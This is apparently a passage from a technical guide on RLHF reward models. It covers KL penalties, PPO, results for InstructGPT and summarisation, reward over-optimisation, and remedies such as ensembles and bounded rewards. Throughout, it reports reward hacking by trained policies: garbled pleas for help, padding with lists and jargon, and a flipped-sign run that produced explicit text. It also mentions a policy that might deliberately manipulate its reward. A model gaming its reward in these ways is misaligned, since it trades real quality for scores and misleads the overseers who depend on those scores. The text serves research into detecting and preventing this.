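|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary A | 0.4 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Summary B | 1.2 | 14 | 0.5 | −0.2 |

With the weaker penalty, B still has the higher total reward. Doubling β reverses the order, so training would favour the summary with the lower reward model score.

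The penalty helps keep the policy from collapsing into a single way of writing, and it keeps the text similar to the reward model's training data. In the story-continuation tasks of Ziegler and colleagues, the penalty also had to keep the text coherent and on topic, because labelers judged only the style. Without it, a policy trained to write positive text produced strings such as "flowed instantly easily easily easily".

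In this notation, the theoretically best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(r/β). With β at 0.05, it would raise the odds of B over A by a factor of e^16, or almost nine million. Real training stops well short of that. In a simulated task where Ziegler and colleagues could estimate the ideal, their policy was still clearly below it after two million samples, though more training closed most of the gap.

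How far a policy moves from the starting model depends strongly on β. Stiennon and colleagues trained three policies against the same reward model with β at 0.10, 0.07 and 0.05, and these ended 3.8, 9.4 and 19.0 nats from the starting model. Ziegler and colleagues found that even runs with the same β could end at quite different distances, so for some experiments they chose a target KL and adjusted β by up to 2 per cent per update, raising it when the KL was above the target and lowering it when the KL was below.

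At the same average reward, labelers judged summaries from best-of-N and PPO to be of similar quality, but PPO had moved further from the supervised model. The final 1.3-billion-parameter policy had a KL divergence of 18 nats from that model. By the formula, best-of-N would need about 180 million samples per post to reach the same KL. Some of PPO's movement must change the text without raising the score, so a KL that is safe for one method may not be safe for the other. Pushing the score too far with either method eventually makes outputs worse, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports that quality follows a different curve for each.

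### Why PPO needs a value function

A reward of 0.5 is good for a post that is hard to summarise but poor for an easy one. PPO therefore trains a value function to predict, at each token, the reward that the response will earn. If the prediction rises from 0.2 before the summary begins to 0.45 after the words "Going on my first ever date", PPO attributes the increase to those words and makes them more likely. Subtracting the earlier prediction also removes the arbitrary constant that comparisons leave in the scores for each prompt, because the prediction includes it too.

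For the 6.7-billion-parameter summariser, each round of training went as follows:

1. The policy wrote summaries of 256 posts.
2. The reward model scored them, and the code subtracted the KL penalty.
3. The code compared the rewards with the value function's predictions.
4. PPO updated the policy and the value function, using the batch four times.

The rounds continued until the policy had written a million summaries. PPO also limits the size of each update. With the setting Ouyang and colleagues used, once a token's probability has changed by 20 per cent since the policy wrote the batch, moving it further in the same direction brings no more benefit.

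Ziegler and colleagues used one network for both the policy and the value function. Early in training, the value function's predictions are poor and need large corrections, and in a shared network those corrections also change the weights that produce the text. Stiennon and colleagues found that this partly destroyed the pretrained policy. When they compared the two designs directly, separate networks reached a clearly higher reward but used more memory.

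Separate networks also let the researchers initialise the value function from the reward model. This is a natural starting point because the reward model's output at the end token is the score, and its backbone has already learned to predict which summaries labelers prefer.

### Results in summarisation

Reinforcement learning needs no example summaries, so Stiennon and colleagues could train their policies on a larger set of 287,790 posts, holding out about 5 per cent. Only the supervised models needed the filtered set, whose summaries were 24 to 48 tokens long. The trained policies tended to write close to 48 tokens, and the filter ensured that some of the posters' summaries were equally long, so the researchers could later compare summaries of similar length.

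Labelers compared each model's summaries with the posters' own. They preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter feedback model's summaries 61 per cent of the time, the 6.7-billion-parameter feedback model's about 70 per cent of the time, and those of a supervised model ten times the size of the smaller feedback model 43 per cent of the time. When labelers rated summaries separately, they gave 7 out of 7 to 45 per cent of the larger feedback model's summaries, compared with 20 per cent for the supervised model of the same size and 23 per cent for the posters. The biggest improvement was in how much of the important information the summaries covered. Unlike the 2019 summariser, the larger feedback model did not rely on copying, and it reused slightly less of the posts' wording than the supervised model did.

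Longer summaries can cover more, so length could explain part of the result. Stiennon and colleagues fitted a logistic regression that predicted labelers' choices from the models that wrote the summaries and the log ratio of the summaries' lengths. They then set the log ratio to zero to estimate how often each model would win if the lengths were equal. The larger feedback model's win rate fell to about 65 per cent, and length accounted for roughly a third of its lead over the supervised model of the same size.

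The policies also summarised news articles, although their feedback training had used only Reddit posts. Labelers rated the results out of 7:

| Source of the news summary | Average length in characters | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on Reddit | 127 | 4.41 |
| 6.7B feedback model, trained on Reddit | 175 | 5.25 |
| 6.7B supervised model, trained on news | 300 | 5.40 |
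| Reference summary | 314 | 5.54 |
| T5, a Google model trained on news | 316 | 5.92 |
| First three sentences of the article | 475 | 6.23 |

The feedback model transferred impressively to news, nearly matching a model of its own size that had trained on news, with summaries little more than half as long. In its announcement, OpenAI also says that the feedback model beats the reference summaries once length is controlled, but that depends on the length chosen. The feedback model's ratings rose by 0.87 for every extra 100 characters, so extending this trend to 314 characters puts it far ahead. But its usual length was 175 characters, with a standard deviation of only 30, so it hardly ever wrote anything that long. At 175 characters, the trend for reference summaries gives a rating of about 5.35, slightly above the feedback model's 5.25.

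Training the larger policy took about 320 GPU-days. The supervised models in the comparison imitated summaries that Reddit users had written. Stiennon and colleagues did not pay skilled labelers to spend the same number of hours writing good summaries instead, which they said would have been prohibitively expensive. Their results therefore show that learning from careful comparisons beats imitating freely available text of mixed quality, but not that comparing summaries is a better use of a labeler's time than writing them.

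### Results for InstructGPT

Ouyang and colleagues did pay labelers to write examples, so their supervised model is a better baseline. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with written responses, then used PPO with β set to 0.02. The policies wrote 256,000 responses to about 31,000 customer prompts, roughly eight per prompt. For the test, labelers judged responses to prompts from other customers.

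Labelers preferred the responses of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 of the same size 85 per cent of the time. Without instruction training, GPT-3 often continues a request instead of answering it, so the researchers also tried adding a few worked examples to its prompt. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to this few-shot version 71 per cent of the time. Labelers who had supplied no training data had similar preferences.

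On closed tasks, where the response should use only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up 21 per cent of the time, compared with 41 per cent for GPT-3. The large InstructGPT was about as biased as GPT-3 on two bias tests, and more biased when the prompt asked for respectful, unbiased text. The tests use pairs of sentences that differ only in, for example, a pronoun, and the researchers treated a model as less biased if it gave the two sentences more equal probabilities. This measure is crude, because a model that confidently prefers the less stereotypical sentence also counts as biased.

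The extra training took far less compute than pretraining. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days (one is a day's work for a computer doing 10^15 operations per second). Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 and its reinforcement learning took 60, together less than 2 per cent of the compute used for pretraining.

### What the reward model added to supervised examples

The largest InstructGPT beat the SFT model of the same size 73 per cent of the time, so the reward model clearly added something that the supervised examples alone had not. On the Bradley-Terry scale, that win rate is a gap of 1.0, and InstructGPT's 85 per cent win rate over GPT-3 is a gap of 1.7. This suggests that about 60 per cent of the total improvement came from reinforcement learning and the rest from supervised examples. The estimate is only approximate, since the same method would put few-shot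 GPT-3 slightly ahead of the SFT model, but the researchers found that it was behind.

Two differences in training make it harder to attribute the improvement to the reward model. Labelers wrote about 89 per cent of the prompts in the SFT dataset, while customers supplied all the PPO and test prompts and most of the reward model's. Some of the improvement may therefore come from training on more realistic requests. The policy also started from a different version of the SFT model than the one it was compared with. That version had trained for two epochs instead of 16, with some pretraining text mixed in.

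The size of the contribution also depends on the quality measured. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* gives figures for all three models:

| | GPT-3 | SFT | InstructGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made-up information on customer prompts | 41% | 8% | 17% |
| TruthfulQA score (higher is better) | 0.224 | 0.206 | 0.413 |
| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.233 | 0.199 | 0.196 |

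The SFT model made things up less than half as often as InstructGPT did. So the fall from 41 per cent came from the supervised examples, and reinforcement learning seems to have undone part of it. The paper presents the fall as a benefit of InstructGPT, whose figure of 21 per cent combines models of several sizes. One possible reason for the difference is that the SFT model imitated short answers, which leave less room to invent anything. The responses labelers wrote to their own prompts averaged only 38 tokens. A reward model that favours fuller answers would push the policy towards longer responses, with more room for invention.

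By contrast, supervised examples didn't help on TruthfulQA, which asks questions that invite common misconceptions, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. Scores improved only with reinforcement learning. Most of the fall in toxicity came with the supervised examples. The toxicity row covers prompts that asked for respectful text. When the prompt asked for offensive text instead, InstructGPT had a higher toxicity score (0.400) than the SFT model (0.256), which fits the training labels, since they put helpfulness first.

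### Losses on public benchmarks and the pretraining mix

Reinforcement learning on customer prompts made the models worse at some standard tests, a cost that Ouyang and colleagues call an "alignment tax". To reduce it, they continued to train the policy on ordinary pretraining text during PPO. The full objective, which training maximises, is the average of

r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x)]

over the policy's responses, plus γ times the average log probability that the policy gives to pretraining text. For each small batch, the code calculates the gradient of both parts and adds them together. The researchers set γ to 27.8 and used eight pretraining examples for every response, which doubled the training time. InstructGPT normally means this version. The table shows scores for the 175-billion-parameter models, with a few solved examples in each prompt:

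| Test | GPT-3 | SFT | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2, questions about a passage | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP, reading with some arithmetic | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag, choosing a likely continuation | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

The mix recovered most of the losses without much effect on labelers' preferences. It worked less well when the prompt contained no solved examples. Without them, GPT-3 scored 27.5 on DROP and InstructGPT scored 15.2. The SFT model scored 15.8 on the same test, so the reward model and PPO can't have caused most of that loss.

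Ouyang and colleagues tested a stronger KL penalty on the smallest model as a potentially simpler way to keep the policy close to its starting point, measuring the penalty from the original GPT-3. Even with β at 2.0, a hundred times the usual value, scores on DROP and SQuAD did not fully recover, and the reward fell sharply. This makes sense because the penalty applies only to responses to customer prompts. It doesn't directly stop the policy from changing on other kinds of text, while the pretraining mix keeps training it on such text.

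### Choosing checkpoints and prompts

Ouyang and colleagues also used the reward model in place of labelers to choose among candidate models and prompts. They picked the final SFT models by the average score of their responses, which predicted people's preferences better than the validation loss did. They also fine-tuned GPT-3 on FLAN and T0, two large collections of standard language tasks, and chose the best checkpoint of each in the same way. For the few-shot baseline, two of the researchers each spent an hour looking for worked examples that would make GPT-3 follow instructions, and the team used the examples that produced the highest scores.

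This made the baselines stronger, since each was represented by the version that the reward model scored highest. Labelers still preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model 78 per cent of the time and to the T0 model 79 per cent of the time. The researchers used human ratings to choose among the final PPO models, because these had been trained to raise the reward model's score and a high score would have been weak evidence of quality.

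Stiennon and colleagues also used their reward model to check their data. Posters' summaries that the filters removed scored on average more than 0.5 points lower than those the filters kept, which supports removing them.

### A flipped sign

During the work on story continuations, Ziegler and colleagues changed their code and accidentally reversed the sign of the reward. Normally this would produce gibberish, because reversing the whole reward also turns the KL penalty into a bonus for unnatural text. But the same bug reversed the sign of the penalty as well, so the two errors cancelled for that term. In effect, the policy trained on

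−r(x, y) − β log [π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)],

where ρ is the original language model. It learned to write fluent text with the lowest possible score. The instructions had told labelers to treat sexually explicit text as strongly negative, and the policy soon wrote nothing else, however innocent the opening of the story.

The researchers were asleep while this happened and noticed only after training had finished. A chart of the reward might not have revealed the problem, because the quantity PPO was maximising would have risen as it does in a healthy run. A simple precaution before starting a run is to score a few obviously good and bad responses with the exact code that computes the training reward, and check that they are ranked correctly. Reading samples during training would also expose the problem quickly. Ziegler and colleagues suggested a process like Toyota's Andon cord, which lets any factory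 worker stop the production line, so that any labeler who saw such text could stop the training.

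## When optimising the score makes outputs worse

Training against a reward model can produce bad text even when the code is correct. The score only approximates what people prefer, and the approximation gets worse as the policy's outputs become less like the text the reward model was trained on. Past some point, the score keeps rising while people judge the outputs as getting worse, which is called over-optimisation.

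### The summariser that asked for help

To measure over-optimisation, Stiennon and colleagues trained PPO policies against an earlier version of their 1.3-billion-parameter reward model, using a range of KL penalties. Labelers then compared each policy's summaries with the posters' own. Policies that stayed fairly close to the supervised model wrote better summaries than it did. As the penalty weakened, people's preference for the summaries first fell short of the reward model's predictions and then declined. At the weakest penalties, the reward model's score was anti-correlated with human preference.

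One of these policies ended 250 nats from the supervised model, compared with 14 and 18 nats for the final summarisers. The appendix prints eight of this policy's summaries. One, about a broken fridge, begins "landlord stubbornly postponees gettin fridge repair despite tried reasonable compromise offer???". All eight contain "negatively effecting" and "???", and end with a plea such as "pls halp". Six mention an attempted compromise. They still convey the rough gist of each post. The pleas probably exaggerate a shortcut that also appeared in the probes, where the final 1.3-billion-parameter reward model often scored a summary higher for ending in "What should I do?".

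Optimising for ROUGE makes outputs worse in the same way, and in the best-of-N tests this happened sooner than with even a reward model trained on only about three quarters of the data. A learned score can therefore be optimised further than word overlap before outputs get worse, but not indefinitely.

### How selection finds errors

A summary can get a high score because it is good or because the reward model overrates it. Searching for high scores favours both.

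Suppose the true quality of a policy's summaries follows a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the reward model's score for each summary is its quality plus an independent error with the same distribution. This reward model ranks a respectable 75 per cent of pairs correctly. In best-of-N sampling, the winner's score is, on average, half quality and half error. With N = 64, the winner's score averages 3.3, but its quality averages only 1.7.

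That is disappointing but harmless, because quality still rises with N. Now suppose that 1 per cent of the summaries have a true quality of −2 but contain a trick, such as a plea for help, that makes the reward model score them above all the others.

| N | Winner's score without the trick | Winner's quality without the trick | Chance that a trick summary wins | Winner's quality with the trick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
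| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1% | −0.02 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.73 | 4% | 0.62 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.25 | 15% | 0.77 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.66 | 47% | −0.08 |
| 256 | 4.0 | 2.00 | 92% | −1.69 |

With the trick, quality rises and then collapses as optimisation continues. Accuracy on random pairs falls only from 75 to about 73.6 per cent, because just 2 per cent of the pairs include a summary that uses the trick, so a developer checking held-out comparisons would hardly notice the drop.

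Over-optimisation is a different problem from reward overfitting, which shows up as poor accuracy on held-out comparisons. A reward model can predict held-out comparisons accurately and still be exploitable, because these comparisons resemble the training data and contain few of the texts that a strong search for high scores will find.

How output quality changes under optimisation depends on where the score's errors lie. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) notes that adding a constant to every true score makes all of them wrong but leaves the ranking intact, so best-of-N does no harm. It also describes research that found four possible patterns, including steady improvement and immediate decline. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, reports that quality inevitably rises and then falls for a broad class of methods that select among sampled responses.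 In the example above, whether this happens depends on whether the trick exists, so it can be inevitable only under assumptions about the errors.

### Fitting the curve with a synthetic judge

Human judgments are too expensive to map the whole curve, so Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton of OpenAI replaced the labellers with a model in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). They treated the scores of the 6-billion-parameter InstructGPT reward model as the truth and called it the gold model. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of responses, marking the higher-scoring response in each pair as preferred. They kept 10 per cent of the pairs for validation and trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on the rest. They then optimised a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against each proxy and tracked the gold model's scores for the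 policy's responses.

They measured distance from the starting policy as d, the square root of the KL divergence. With R as the gain in gold score, the curves that fitted best were

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-N, and

R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning.

The number α sets the size of the early gain and β the strength of the decline. Both depend on the reward model and the method. The researchers chose the best-of-N formula using data up to N = 1,000 (about 6 nats), and it correctly predicted results up to N = 60,000 (about 10 nats). The formula for reinforcement learning has an infinite slope at d = 0, so it can't be right very close to the start.

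The best-of-N curve peaks at d = α/(2β). For example, if α = 1 and β = 0.25, the peak is at d = 2, which is 4 nats of KL or about 150 samples. The whole gain disappears at twice the peak's d, or four times its KL. For reinforcement learning, the peak is at d = e^(α/β − 1), and the gain disappears at about 7.4 times the peak's KL. The decline is slower, but reinforcement learning uses much more KL for the same improvement. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold score against the proxy score, the two methods looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a slightly higher peak.

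Larger reward models did better. For reinforcement learning, α hardly changed as the proxy grew, while β fell smoothly, so the gold score peaked later and higher. Training on more comparisons also raised the gold score, though less regularly. Below about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Repeating the data made little difference: four passes over 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.684, against 0.686 for one pass, while one pass over 8,000 comparisons gave 0.655.

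A 6-billion-parameter policy gained less from optimisation than the 1.2-billion-parameter one because it started out better, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL. The gap between proxy and gold scores was also nearly the same, so the larger policy did not exploit the reward model more than the smaller one did. The comparison covers only two sizes, and the researchers warn that the pattern might not hold for a policy capable of deliberately manipulating its reward.

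Surprisingly, policies trained with and without the KL penalty had the same gold score at any given distance. The penalty only made training settle at a shorter distance, much as stopping early would. The researchers caution that this result may depend on their training settings.

### What the gold model can't show

The synthetic design leaves out the gap between labels and what people want. If labelers prefer confident mistakes, a gold model trained on their choices will score those mistakes highly, and a policy that learns to make them will seem to improve. The 2019 summariser's copying of its input was an error of this kind.

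For one riddle in the appendix, "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the gold score fell and then rose as a small proxy chose from more samples. Among 10 samples, the proxy picked "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Among 100, it picked an answer about a tornado, which scored −0.34, a drop that looks like over-optimisation. Among 30,000, it picked an answer about a pothole, which scored 0.55, higher than the sponge.

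The gold model and its proxies also came from the same family of language models, so they may have shared errors that real labelers would not, and the labels contained no noise. The human results on summaries are the best evidence that the rise and fall isn't an artefact of the design, but they cover only one task and don't test the formulas.

Optimising too far can also make outputs worse in direct preference optimisation and similar methods, which don't use a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning extends to these methods. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments in place of the gold score and found that the formula's typical error was half that of a quadratic curve in KL.

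### How far more data and larger models help

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL budget, the distance the policy may move.

M comparisons involve at most 2M different responses, and they carry no information about any others because the theoretical model treats the qualities of different responses as independent. If quality follows a normal distribution, the best of 2M responses is on average at most √(2 log 2M) standard deviations above the mean. Under these assumptions, no training method can beat that limit. A real reward model generalises from one response to similar ones, which the theoretical model represents only crudely.

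The experiments nevertheless match the formula well. Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter reward model to supply the labels, and trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, each with a scalar head, on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They then chose the best of up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts and recorded the highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, √log M explained 99.2 per cent of the variation in these peaks, log M explained 99.0 per cent, and M explained only 57 per cent. The first two fits are almost equally good, but for the larger proxies, with noiseless labels, √log M was significantly better than log M.

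If the gain is proportional to √log M, where M is the number of comparisons, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises it by only about 40 per cent. The safe KL budget should grow as log M, so doubling the data adds about 0.7 nats, which in best-of-N sampling is equivalent to roughly doubling N. This is a useful rule of thumb for best-of-N, but the number doesn't carry over to PPO because PPO uses KL very differently. Aouad and colleagues list human preferences and actual policy training as future work.

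Results from *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) suggest that a larger policy can't make up for a bad reward. The paper trained models of several sizes with two reward designs. With the weaker design, even the 32-billion-parameter model's outputs were worse than those of its supervised starting point in 55 per cent of comparisons, compared with 26 per cent for the better design. The sizes appear to be those of the trained models, not of reward models, so this doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues.

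### Stopping early and collecting fresh comparisons

The simplest remedy is to stop before quality peaks, either by ending training or by strengthening the KL penalty. Both methods require a measure of quality other than the score, and both limit good changes along with bad ones. In an experiment with a single reward model and noisy labels, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, needed a penalty coefficient of 0.2 to prevent the decline in quality, and this clearly reduced the policy's final quality.

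Collecting new comparisons attacks the cause, because the reward model learns about the text that the policy now writes. Gao and colleagues used their formula to estimate the benefit. If a policy covers the distance d in k equal rounds, with a new reward model for each, the gains add up to

k × (d/k) × [α − β log(d/k)] = d(α − β log d + β log k).

The extra gain with k rounds is βd log k, so going from two rounds to four adds only as much as going from one to two. The calculation assumes that α and β stay the same in every round and that the distances add up. The researchers tested neither assumption.

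*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) ran several rounds, with a gold model as the judge. Over-optimisation decreased with each round, but the improvement began to level off after three. Restarting each round from the original policy was the most robust choice, although it left less room for optimisation. Restarting keeps the policy from carrying score-raising tricks learned in one round into the next. Stiennon and colleagues trained four versions of their reward model, so they had probably gained most of the available benefit.

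### Ensembles and uncertainty penalties

An ensemble of reward models can expose a trick that fools only one of its members. Coste and colleagues trained five reward models on the same data with different random seeds and combined their scores in three ways. They took the mean, took the lowest score, or subtracted a multiple of the variance from the mean. An invented example shows the difference, with a variance penalty of 0.5:

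| Response | Five scores | Mean | Lowest | Mean minus penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good summary | 1.2, 1.3, 1.3, 1.3, 1.4 | 1.30 | 1.2 | 1.30 |
| Summary with a trick | 0.9, 1.0, 1.0, 1.1, 4.0 | 1.60 | 0.9 | 0.88 |

The mean favours the trick, while the other two rules reject it.

Coste and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter gold model and reversed 25 per cent of the labels in some experiments to imitate human disagreement. In best-of-N sampling with up to 12,500 responses, the gold score did not decline under the two cautious rules, but it did decline under the mean when the labels were noisy. Ensembles improved the final gold score over a single reward model by about 30 per cent with clean labels and 75 per cent with noisy ones. With PPO, the cautious rules reduced over-optimisation but prevented it only when combined with a KL penalty of 0.01, a twentieth of what a single reward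 model needed. An ensemble of four or five reward models was large enough.

Developers may see smaller gains than these. The reward models were trained for five epochs, so some of the noise that the ensemble removed may have come from overfitting. Training for a single epoch would have reduced that overfitting with less compute than an ensemble.

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, reached a less optimistic conclusion using human comparisons. They pretrained five copies of Google's T5 language model at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, and fine-tuned each copy five times. The reward models had almost identical accuracy on held-out comparisons. For Reddit summaries, the largest ones averaged 71.4 per cent with a standard deviation of 0.8. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 responses, they gave the highest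 score to different responses more than half the time.

Ensembles are useful because their reward models differ. On Reddit summaries, best-of-N with a single reward model beat the supervised model 85.3 per cent of the time, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3 per cent with an ensemble that varied only the fine-tuning seed, and 90 per cent with one that varied the pretraining seed. Pretraining five models is far too expensive for most developers, but combining reward models built on different public backbones might have a similar effect.

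Each reward model may add a different arbitrary constant to its scores for a given prompt, so the lowest score could come from whichever model happens to have the lowest constant. Eisenstein and colleagues also added a small term to the loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero, which makes the models' scores comparable.

Even the most varied ensembles failed when all the members made the same mistake. In training for helpfulness, the share of answers containing a list rose from about 8 per cent in the human data to roughly 50 per cent. Reddit summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. In training for factual accuracy, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which avoids errors. The members all scored these changes as improvements, so a penalty for disagreement would not have helped. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles measure uncertainty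 well near the training data but underestimate it far from that data, where a policy ends up.

The two studies are compatible, because Coste and colleagues added only random errors to their labels, while human data also contains systematic errors. For a real project, the results of Eisenstein and colleagues are the better guide. An ensemble also multiplies the memory and computation needed for scoring. *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) tries to avoid this extra memory and computation by estimating uncertainty from a single trained reward model.

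### Bounded rewards

Another remedy limits how much a policy can gain from an extreme score. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) replaces the score r with

σ(r − r_ref),

where r_ref is the score of a reference response to the same prompt. This is the Bradley-Terry probability that the new response would beat the reference, and the method averages it over several references. If the reference scores 0.4, a response that scores 1.2 earns 0.69, one that scores 5 earns 0.99, and one that scores 10 earns 0.9999. The policy gains almost nothing by pushing the score from 5 to 10, where the reward model is least reliable. Subtracting the reference also removes the arbitrary constant for each prompt.

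A trick that raises a mediocre response's score from 0.4 to 5 still increases a bounded reward. Bounding the reward also can't improve best-of-N sampling, because σ preserves the order of the scores, so it is useful only for reinforcement learning.

### Noticing the decline during training

The reward curve rises in both good and bad runs, so developers need a second measurement to detect over-optimisation. The most reliable one is to have people compare the current policy's outputs with a fixed baseline at regular intervals, as Stiennon and colleagues did.

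A second model can judge outputs more often, but it should not be trained on the same comparisons as the reward model being optimised. Eisenstein and colleagues used two automatic judges, a larger reward model trained on the same data and a general language model not trained on it. The general model detected more over-optimisation, apparently because the larger reward model had learned from the shared data some of the errors that the policies were exploiting.

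Where correct answers exist, developers can track the score and true accuracy together. *Better Call Reward* (2026) did this for a model trained on legal reasoning:

| Training step | KL from the start | Proxy reward | Accuracy on 84 held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 0.0009 | −0.350 | 50% |
| 30 | 0.0020 | −0.342 | 44% |
| 45 | 0.0073 | −0.088 | 33% |

The reward rose while accuracy fell, and the correlation between reward and correctness over recent samples stayed near zero. By the end of training, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions had dropped by 43 percentage points, and the answers had become longer, with more citations and legal jargon. The decline began when the KL was below 0.01 nats, so a small KL does not guarantee that accuracy will hold up when the reward is poor.

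Disagreement within an ensemble of reward models is a warning sign that is easy to measure and needs no labels. When Coste and colleagues trained a policy on the mean score with clean labels, the variance between the five reward models almost tripled. With noisy labels, it rose about 2.5-fold, but only by about 20 per cent when the reward included a variance penalty. Eisenstein and colleagues likewise found that reward models agreed less about a policy's outputs as training went on. Disagreement does not reveal errors that all the models share.

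Simple statistics can catch some of these failures. Length, the share of answers with lists and the amount of copied text take almost no computation to measure, and a sharp departure from their values in the human data is a reason to read samples. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that had learned to overrate apologies, and shows that the policy's hidden states differ clearly between over-optimised and normal responses. Its method feeds those hidden states to the reward model so that the scores can adapt as the policy changes. The published comparison covers only 16 responses, so hidden states are a promising warning sign that still needs testing.

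## When a scalar score is the right choice

A scalar head is one of several ways to produce a reward for a language model's responses. A developer can also have another language model write an assessment of each response, use the policy's own probabilities as the score, turn a written rubric into points or, for some tasks, check the answer with a program. The best choice depends on the task, the data and the number of responses to score.

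### How the alternatives produce a score

A generative reward model, or judge, keeps the language model's output layer, so it can write a critique of two responses and end with a verdict such as "A". For reinforcement learning, developers have to convert the verdict into a number. One common method pairs each new response with a reference response and uses the probability the judge assigns to the token "A" as the score. Some judges instead write a mark out of ten for each response.

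Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy directly on comparisons, uses an implicit reward,

r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π is the policy, π_ref is its starting model and β is a fixed number. This is the formula for the ideal policy under a KL penalty, solved for the reward. The constant it leaves out is the same for every response to a prompt, so it cancels in a comparison. If β is 0.1 and training has made a summary three times as likely, its implicit reward is 0.11. DPO puts these rewards into the Bradley-Terry loss in place of the scores from a head.

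A rubric lists criteria for a good response. For the beach post, it might give two points for mentioning that this is the man's first ever date and one for mentioning the cycling. A judge marks the response against each item and adds up the points. An automatic check is simpler. It compares a final answer with the known one, or runs tests on code, and returns 1 or 0.

| Source of the reward | Work per response | Data needed | What a developer can inspect |
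|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | One pass through the network | Comparisons | The score only |
| Generative judge | A written critique, often several | Comparisons, unless an existing model is good enough | The critique |
| Implicit reward | One pass each through the policy and its starting model | Comparisons | A log ratio for each token |
| Rubric | A judgment on each criterion | Good criteria and a capable judge | The mark for each criterion |
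| Automatic check | Running a program | Correct answers or tests | The rule and its result |

### What a written judgment costs

A scalar head needs one pass through the network, while a judge needs another pass for every token it writes. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026) gives typical times of 10 to 70 milliseconds for specialised models that return a decision directly and 0.5 to 5 seconds for language models that generate text. The cost per decision can be 40 to 400 times higher for generated text. These are rough figures for decision models in general that vary with hardware and model size. The difference matters in reinforcement learning. Scoring InstructGPT's 256,000 training responses one at a time would take about 3.6 hours at 50 milliseconds each and 142 hours at 2 seconds each. Running many judgments in parallel shortens the wait but doesn't reduce the computation.

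Judges that compare responses can require even more computation. Eight responses to one prompt form 28 pairs, and judging each pair eight times to reduce noise takes 224 written judgments. A scalar head would score the same responses in eight passes.

### Accuracy with the same backbone

The argument for using a judge that writes critiques, despite this drawback, is that a scalar head can't work through a calculation or check a claim step by step before it scores. It relies on the features in the hidden state that predicted the labelers' choices, and some of these are superficial, like the closing "What should I do?" in the Reddit summaries. *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) argues that scalar models also generalise poorly across different kinds of input. A judge can write several critiques and combine their scores, whereas rerunning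 a scalar model returns the same score every time.

Liu and colleagues, who work at the Chinese company DeepSeek, tested this by building both kinds of model on Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, using the same training data as far as the methods allowed. Their judge, DeepSeek-GRM, writes its own principles for each prompt, then a critique, then a mark from 1 to 10 for each response. The table shows accuracy on four benchmarks:

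| Model | RewardBench | PPE, human preference | PPE, correctness | RMB | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scalar head | 81.7 | 68.3 | 66.7 | 57.9 | 68.6 |
| Judge, one critique | 86.0 | 64.7 | 59.8 | 69.0 | 69.9 |
| Judge, 32 critiques | 88.5 | 65.3 | 60.4 | 69.0 | 71.0 |
| Judge, 32 critiques with weak ones filtered out | 90.4 | 67.2 | 63.2 | 70.3 | 72.8 |

With one critique, the judge averages only 1.3 points higher than the scalar head. It leads by 11 points on RMB but trails by 7 on questions with verifiable answers, which is surprising because step-by-step reasoning should help most on such questions. Liu and colleagues suggest that the hidden states already contain useful features of the reasoning, while a judge must itself reason well to examine a solution properly.

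The single critique in the table used the most probable token at each step. Combining critiques requires random sampling, and one randomly sampled critique scored 67.9 on average, slightly below the scalar head's score. Much of the judge's lead therefore comes from combining several critiques. The filter in the last row is a scalar reward model trained to predict whether a critique leads to the right verdict, so the strongest system here uses both critiques and scalar scores.

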